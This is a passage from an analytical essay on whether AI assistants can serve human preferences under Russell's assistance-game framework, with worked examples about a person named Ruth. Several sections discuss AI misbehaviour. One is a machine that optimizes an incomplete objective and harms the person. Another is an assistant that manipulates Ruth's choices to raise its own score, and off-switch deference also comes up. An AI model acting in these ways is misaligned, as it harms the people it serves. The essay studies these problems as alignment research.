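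One of Zame's theorems, which implied that such a ranking would have to treat almost all pairs of futures as tied, was wrong. In a correction that repeats the title of Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen showed that a ranking can meet all the conditions and still rank one future above the other in almost every pair. The other theorems stand, so the remaining problem is that no one could program a machine to follow these rankings.

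Dropping any one of the conditions avoids the problem. A discounted sum is easy to write down, but it is not patient. The overtaking rule, which prefers a future if its running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed margin, is patient but has gaps. If one future is good in odd years and another in even years, the difference between their totals runs 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and the rule ranks neither higher. If the future is finite, say 480 months, adding up the months is enough to give a patient ranking. The theorems are therefore a problem for Russell's definition only for someone whose concern has no end, no discount and no gaps. Ruth cares what happens to her town after her death, but that is much less than caring equally about every year of an endless future.

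### Building a house from 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities

Experiments show that a machine can help someone even when there are far too many possible objectives to list. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person knows what the finished house should look like. Each of the 1,100 locations in the building space is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. Each goal ranks every arrangement of blocks by how many changes would turn it into the finished house, so correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

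The assistant never ranks the possible goals. A neural network estimates the probability of each kind of block at each location, which requires 11,000 probabilities. The network also predicts what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

Separating prediction from action in this way was important. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard method that learns to act directly from rewards. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The new assistant built about 26 percent of each house when it worked with a realistic simulated person. With its help, that person placed or removed 179 blocks instead of 245, and slightly more of the house got finished.

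Real participants then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it often removed the remaining wrong blocks itself after someone removed one or two.

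This is good evidence that an assistant can help even when the number of possible goals is huge, but the task made this easier in two ways. Each block counts separately towards the objective, so a house without a door scores almost as well as a finished one, and this independence keeps the ranking short to write down. The participants also saw the goal on the screen as a transparent blueprint, so they didn't have to imagine it or decide whether they liked it, whereas Ruth has no blueprint of her next forty years.

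### A guarantee and its conditions

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) proves how well a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate. In each round, the person has one of N possible preferences and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With 100 possible preferences, ten actions and ten responses, there are 10¹¹⁰ pairs of strategies, too many to try.

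The proof avoids this search by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu of responses. Each action by the person selects one response, and the person chooses the action whose response best suits that day's preference. Adding another response helps less when the menu already offers more. Because of these diminishing returns, efficient methods can find a menu that is at least a fixed fraction as good as the best one.

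That fraction is 1 − 1/e, so in the long run the pair earns on average at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this level grows roughly as T³ᐟ⁴, so the shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as T¹ᐟ², and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the shortfall per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions has a fast randomized method. The 63 percent is a guaranteed minimum, so a pair may do much better in practice.

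The conditions fit everyday errands better than whole lives. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the original game, and the person knows their own preference each time. Few people would follow the demanding procedure the conditions also require, which is to calculate a joint plan for both players from their past preferences, play their own part of it, and change the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

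The guarantee allows preferences to differ from round to round, but not to respond to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which the assistant has to guess which of three things the person wants, and the person has only two signals. An opponent who chooses each want after seeing all the earlier play can hold the two players to half the rewards, although some fixed pair of strategies would have earned at least two thirds. This is a worst case, since real preferences do not change in order to defeat an assistant, but the guarantee still does not cover an assistant that influences what Ruth wants.

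Running time is the largest obstacle for complete futures, because it grows with a power of N. Even if each of Ruth's 4,800 numbers could take only two values, there would be 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible rankings, or about 10¹⁴⁴⁵, and a method that had to consider each one would never finish. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case Russell's definition describes, a long interaction under one lasting preference.

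### Dividing the tasks

An assistant needs a compact rule that describes Ruth's preferences, some measure of its uncertainty about them, and a way to use the rule to compare the few futures it can predict in any detail. It would be useful if it found a plan clearly better than the one Ruth would otherwise follow, even if that plan did not lead to the best future. The building assistant was useful in a similar way, because building with it was easier than building alone.

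One reply to the whole objection is that nobody has to hold the ranking in mind. Ruth doesn't need to store it or search through it, but she does need to compare futures when the assistant describes them, or at least notice when a plan is going wrong, as the participants did when they removed a misplaced block. To do that, she has to imagine the futures well enough to have a view. The assistant can help by describing them or arranging a month by the sea, but she has to form the view herself. The number of futures has little to do with how hard this is, because Ruth would find it just as difficult to choose between the coast and her father if they were the only two futures she had.

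## The defence of the ranking as an idealization

Defenders of Russell's definition can admit that Ruth has no ranking of complete futures in her head. They can call the ranking an idealization, a simplification they know to be false but keep because it makes a problem tractable or gives machines a standard to aim at. "Idealization" covers three separate defences.

| Defence | Claim | What would count against it |
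|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Theorists can start with a complete, fixed ranking and make it more realistic later | Important results fail once they do |
| Standard | An assistant should serve the ranking Ruth would have if she were informed and clear-headed | She could be informed in several ways and end up with different rankings |
| As-if model | People behave roughly as if they had a ranking | Other models predict the same behaviour and lead to different advice |

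### The rigid beam

Russell's *Human Compatible* compares theorems about safe machines to calculations in structural engineering. An engineer may begin by assuming that a steel beam is perfectly rigid, which no beam is, because this makes the forces in a structure easy to calculate. The engineer then checks how far those forces would bend real steel. If the bending is tiny, the calculation should hold for the real structure. If not, the engineer drops the assumption and recalculates, until the remaining assumptions are close enough to the truth. Russell warns that a theorem with false assumptions proves something only about an imaginary world.

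Engineers can make this check because they know how stiff steel is. Nobody has a similar figure for preferences, such as the share of Ruth's important choices that involve gaps. Researchers can still relax the assumptions one at a time and see how the results change. Russell notes that assistance games already have versions for people who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences.

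In Neth's second hotel example, asking first is worth slightly more than booking at once if the person's answers contain no errors. If two percent of the answers are misleading, asking is worth 39.68 and booking is worth 40. The assistant would lose only 0.32 by asking anyway, but an assistant that maximizes expected utility now books without asking. Ignoring such errors therefore does little harm for someone who cares about the average payoff, but it gives the wrong answer for someone who relies on the assistant to ask.

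Dropping completeness weakens the off-switch guarantee, since deferring is then only one of several options that no other option beats. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that safety in off-switch games requires incomplete preferences. If that is right, completeness is hard to defend as a harmless simplification, because dropping it changes which machine to build.

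Changing preferences cause the most trouble for this defence. An engineer who stops assuming rigidity still knows what it means for a building to stay up. But if Ruth ranks the coast and her father differently at thirty and at forty, "the assistant benefits Ruth" has no clear meaning until someone decides which ranking counts.

Hadfield-Menell replied on AXRP that assistance games are mainly an analytical tool. He did not think that building the systems of 2021 as solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because those systems could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough. Asked about the assumption that the person knows a fixed objective θ from the start, he called it wrong but perhaps useful, and offered two ways to read θ. It could stand for what is good for the person overall, which might stay fixed, but the person would not simply know it,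 and its connection to their behaviour could be very complicated. Or it could stand for how they feel from day to day, which people do act on but which changes.

This is a good defence of the model as a way to find problems, since it identifies which assumption fails on each reading. It is less help to Russell's first principle, because a machine whose only objective is to satisfy Ruth's preferences has to know whether that means serving her lasting good or her mood on Tuesday.

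Some conclusions seem to need much less than a full ranking. Russell reports that a machine unsure how much people value some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it. Even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will tend to give the person more options. These results probably come closest to bearing out the beam comparison.

### The cost of leaving something out

The best argument for all-encompassing scope is a theorem about objectives that omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose objective mentions only some of them. They prove that the machine will eventually make the person worse off, by any amount you care to name, under these conditions:

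- The person's utility rises with every feature, and so does the use of limited resources.
- The machine's objective rises with every feature it mentions, and it never changes.
- The machine eventually pushes that objective as high as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded.)
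- Some feature that the objective omits can fall far enough.

Suppose Ruth cares about her craft, x, and her father's wellbeing, y. Both draw on the same time and money, so x + y cannot exceed 6. Her utility is

U = 65 − 64/2ˣ − 64/2ʸ

Each extra unit of either feature adds half as much as the one before. Ruth starts with x = 0 and y = 6 and asks her assistant to improve her craft, without mentioning her father.

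| Craft (x) | Father's wellbeing (y) | Ruth's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 49 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | −191 |
| 10 | −4 | −959 |

The first three steps help her a great deal, but the next three undo all of that benefit. After that, her craft can barely improve, while every further step doubles the harm from her father's decline. The assistant continues because its objective is still rising. If her father's wellbeing cannot fall below 0, she ends up where she started. If it can fall to −4, her utility drops to −959, and it would drop further if the floor were lower.

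The result depends on the exchange getting steadily worse. If Ruth's utility were just x + y, the assistant could keep moving units from her father to her craft without ever lowering it. The theorem would not apply, because the feasible states with utility of, for example, at least 5 would form an infinitely long strip. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee of loss fails whenever the compactness condition does.

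A NeurIPS (2020) review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarized the theorem as showing that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. That fairly explains the size of the loss. The theorem also shows that the machine will move toward the bad part without malice or planning errors, because it takes resources from features missing from its objective to increase those included. The NeurIPS meta-review also recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. Few real machines fully optimize one unchanging objective, so the theorem is better evidence that the danger exists than of how often it arises.

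Learning from the person does not always solve the problem. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) considers a robot that learns from a person's orders. If its model of the person's preferences lacks features they care about, some chance remains that it will act badly, however long it learns. On the AXRP podcast, he gave Facebook as a practical example. Its systems could measure how much people engaged with the site, but not how much they regretted it. Companies can take a long time to notice such a gap and longer to find a better measure.

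Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. In one, the machine leaves every omitted feature exactly as it was, so any gain in its objective is a real gain for the person. In Ruth's case this is safe but useless, because all her time and money are already in use and improving her craft would mean spending less of them on her father.

Another remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective so that it mentions the features that matter most to them at that moment, relative to the resources those features use. The person then gains for a while, provided that the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to react. At the start, a little more craft is worth 64 times as much to Ruth as the same amount of wellbeing for her father. When x reaches 3, the two are worth the same to her, and she should stop the assistant there because it is the best point available. She only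 has to judge which of two small changes matters more to her now, which is much easier than ranking complete futures, although she does have to notice what is happening to her father.

### Full scope with gaps

The theorem gives a strong reason to include everything a person cares about, but no reason to think the person's ordering is complete, because the model assumes a utility function.

A small change to the example separates the two requirements. Suppose Ruth has two utilities, and both include her craft and her father:

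craft-weighted: −256/2ˣ − 64/2ʸ

family-weighted: −64/2ˣ − 256/2ʸ

With x + y = 6, the craft-weighted utility is highest at x = 4 and the family-weighted one at x = 2. Ruth cannot rank the points between them. An assistant that makes a change only when it increases both utilities will raise her craft from 0 to 2 and stop. It never comes near the disaster even though her ordering is incomplete, whereas the assistant that looked only at x had a complete ordering and went straight to the disaster.

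Full scope is not enough for safety either, because an objective can include everything and still misjudge what each thing is worth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that put a little value on a mere means to a goal. Suppose a finished boat is worth 100 points to Ruth and takes fifty weeks to build, and buying tools is worth nothing in itself. If her assistant's objective wrongly awards 5 points for each week of buying tools, the assistant would have her buy tools for ever, because building boats earns an average of only 2 points a week. The error here is one twentieth of the boat's value, and an error of the same proportion is enough to cause severe misalignment in the paper's own example.

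### What Ruth would want if she knew more

A defender can also treat the ranking as an ideal that real people only approach. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. The philosopher Peter Railton added in 1986 that the informed person should say what they would want for their actual, less informed self. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to have clear fluids.

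In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a powerful machine a goal of this kind, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes they shared. Shah has compared assistance games to this proposal, since both describe what people would like from a machine without explaining how to build such a machine.

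This kind of standard handles plain mistakes well. If Ruth wants to resign because she has not heard that the boatyard is closing, her assistant should care about what she would want if she knew. The standard also fits Russell's test with the two films. But complete information might not leave her with one determinate ranking.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can have firsthand knowledge of every life they might lead. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, may be not knowing what other lives society offers. A viewer who has already experienced those other lives can't experience the Amish one accurately. Ruth would have the same trouble with a film of a life spent entirely in her father's town. Erasing her memory between films would keep each experience accurate, but then she couldn't compare the lives.

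J. David Velleman had raised another problem in 1988. The same facts move people differently depending on how they are presented, and no presentation is neutral. Ruth could read that her father would spend eleven hours a day alone, or she could watch him lay the table for one. Neither would mislead her, but she might move to the coast after reading the figure and stay after seeing the table. More facts would not settle which choice is the informed one.

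Connie Rosati questioned the informed person's authority. Someone who had absorbed the details of thousands of possible lives might have a very different character from Ruth's, and Ruth could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should govern her life. Railton's version avoids part of this problem, because the informed Ruth advises the actual one and need not impose her own tastes. But if different routes to full information produce different advisers, their advice may differ too. The defender could then count only the advice they all agree on. That seems sensible, though it would probably leave gaps in the ordering, as requiring several utilities to agree does.

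In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should idealize preferences. People who want to know the time prefer a working watch to a broken one because the time does not depend on the watch. If a life is good for Ruth only because she prefers it, there is no separate fact about her good that her informed preferences could reflect more accurately than her actual ones, so the idealization needs some other justification.

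Sobel replied that people want things as they really are. If Ruth wants a cottage because she believes it is dry, but it is damp, her preference was never for that cottage. This argument is convincing for false beliefs, but it less clearly justifies asking what she would want if she thought a thousand times faster or had become the person she wishes she were.

The same difficulty affects attempts to remove the effects of addiction, bias or ignorance from preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ordering cannot determine what counts as full information or which choices to discard. Someone has to supply those judgments. Russell could accept modest judgments of this kind, since most people agree that a drunken purchase is weak evidence of what someone wants. But the more the standard corrects Ruth's preferences, the more it depends on somebody's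 theory of how she ought to think.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has tried to turn human preferences into a usable utility function. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes human values as contradictory, changeable, open to manipulation and underdefined, and considers underdefinition the hardest problem to handle. His example is an elected leader who starts acting like a tyrant. People know how to respond to tyrants and to elected leaders they dislike, but this leader partly fits both categories, so they may have no preference yet about what to do. Armstrong concludes that machines should be wary of futures so strange that our moral categories no longer apply.

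He also distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their preferences until these agree with each other and with their views about what they should want. Someone who is indifferent to everything is already in this state, because a ranking in which every pair of futures is tied is complete, transitive and perfectly stable. Pushing Ruth towards consistency could therefore remove much of what she cares about.

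Armstrong still wants to end up with a utility function, mainly because he expects preferences without one to drift and lose value. He would build it from partial preferences, such as wanting a friend to come to the cinema, which concern a small piece of the world and ignore the rest. Where the person has no view on how to combine these, Armstrong applies default rules. The defaults guarantee an answer, but part of the resulting ranking depends on which defaults he chose.

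### Predicting people and advising them

The as-if defence avoids questions about ideal selves. The economist Milton Friedman gave its classic statement in 1953, with the example of an expert billiard player. The player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and a theory that assumes he does may predict his shots well even though he has never seen an equation. Ruth could likewise choose as if she had a ranking, and an economist might need nothing more to forecast her spending.

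An assistant also has to decide what would help her, and two models that make the same predictions can imply completely different answers. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that someone who lost at chess wanted to lose. The usual explanation is that the player wanted to win and made mistakes, but other explanations fit the moves just as well.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
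|---|---|---|
| To win | Mostly good moves, with some mistakes | Point out the mistakes |
| To lose | Systematically against their own wishes, with some lapses | Help them lose |
| Nothing | The same moves whatever they want | Nothing in particular |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly | Let them play the same way again |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including every bias. If the assistant knows nothing about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes that the assistant can predict what they would do in every state.

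Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), shows how easily an assistant could turn a preference upside down. Reversing the signs of β and U together changes nothing:

exp(βU) = exp((−β)(−U))

Someone who likes the coast and usually chooses what they like behaves exactly like someone who hates the coast and usually chooses what they hate.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not let us tell Ruth's reward function from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is longer than some absurd ones because it has to specify all her biases in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people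 will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An explanation on which she wants nothing and just behaves as she does only has to describe her behaviour.

They conclude that an assistant cannot get the normative assumptions it needs from observation alone. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what a stranger wants and when the stranger has made a mistake.

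One candidate, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, known as resource rationality, a chess player who wants to win can still be expected to make mistakes, because no player can search every line of play. A planner that works against its owner's wishes makes no sense as a use of limited resources, so the assistant can give it a very low probability. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. But even a rough version would exclude the upside-down explanations, which are the most dangerous.

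Defenders of assistance games can add that the machine need not work everything out from people's actions, because, as Shah points out, a person can simply tell it that some outcome would be terrible. Words are behaviour too, and a machine could in theory take "I want to win" to mean the opposite, so it has to assume that people usually mean roughly what they say. That assumption is hardly controversial. Shah's own worry is that a slightly wrong model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences might give a powerful machine a badly wrong objective.

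The theorem therefore does not rule out assistance games, which have always included a model of how people choose. It does refute the as-if defence on its own terms, since an assistant cannot learn from successful prediction alone whether to help the player win or lose. It also qualifies Russell's third principle, because behaviour can be the ultimate source of information about preferences only for a machine that already makes some correct assumptions about people.

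### Alternatives to the ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge a general-purpose assistant by the standards of a good assistant, not by how well it matches Ruth's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them, and that a system with a narrow job should meet standards for that job.

Part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case concerns machines that work on many tasks. Suppose an assistant tries to maximize its monthly score, earning 5 points for each day of booking travel and 2 for each day of planning Ruth's move. Thirty days of booking travel would earn 150 points and thirty days of planning only 60, so the assistant has an incentive to talk her out of moving. They suggest building machines that can compare histories only when the same tasks come up at the same times. The assistant would then plan the move as well as it could, without any reliable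 tendency to steer Ruth towards easier requests. This design still completely orders the histories within each schedule of tasks, so it limits the use of rankings rather than abolishing them. They also grant that a machine with one overall utility function might be safe if it stayed uncertain about what that function should be, as in an assistance game.

Edelman and colleagues would replace bare orderings with "thick" models of value, which record what people's values are, how they fit together and why people hold them. If Ruth puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. A thick model would distinguish these cases. It could also help in new situations. Someone who asks for help with their health may want energy and enjoyment, and an assistant whose model included this would not plan their whole life around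 living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Probably neither alternative removes the need to compare futures. Suppose the boatyard offers Ruth the apprenticeship while she is at sea and can't be reached, and the yard wants an answer by evening. The standards of a good assistant forbid lying to the yard or forging her signature, and the assistant can obey those without comparing futures. But it may be free either to accept provisionally on her behalf or to let the offer lapse, and under a rule such as "act in her interests" it must choose whichever is better for her. A thick model would help it predict what she would say and why, but it would still have to weigh her reasons if they conflicted.

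Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include this weighing in their own three-stage model of human decisions. A person first evaluates the options by separate values, such as craft and loyalty, then tries to weigh those evaluations against each other, and finally acts on the resulting ordering, which may be incomplete. The person compares only the options at hand, and only after evaluating them by each value. This improves on a ranking of all possible futures because it allows Ruth to reach no verdict and keeps her reasons available to the assistant.

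Defenders of the ranking can ask what makes one set of standards for assistants better than another. If it is better because people's lives go better under it, then choosing standards still requires comparing futures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the standards get their authority from agreement among the people they affect. Those people will have their own views about which futures they want, but they don't need to agree on a ranking to agree that an assistant should not lie.

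The two approaches may also be closer in practice than in theory. Hadfield-Menell argued on AXRP that people can communicate only a limited amount about their goals, and that a system should limit how quickly it changes the world according to how much it has learned about those goals. He reached this rule by studying assistance games, but a good human assistant might follow it without any theory. With Ruth at sea, the rule would let the assistant accept the apprenticeship on terms she could cancel the next day, but not give up the lease on her flat.
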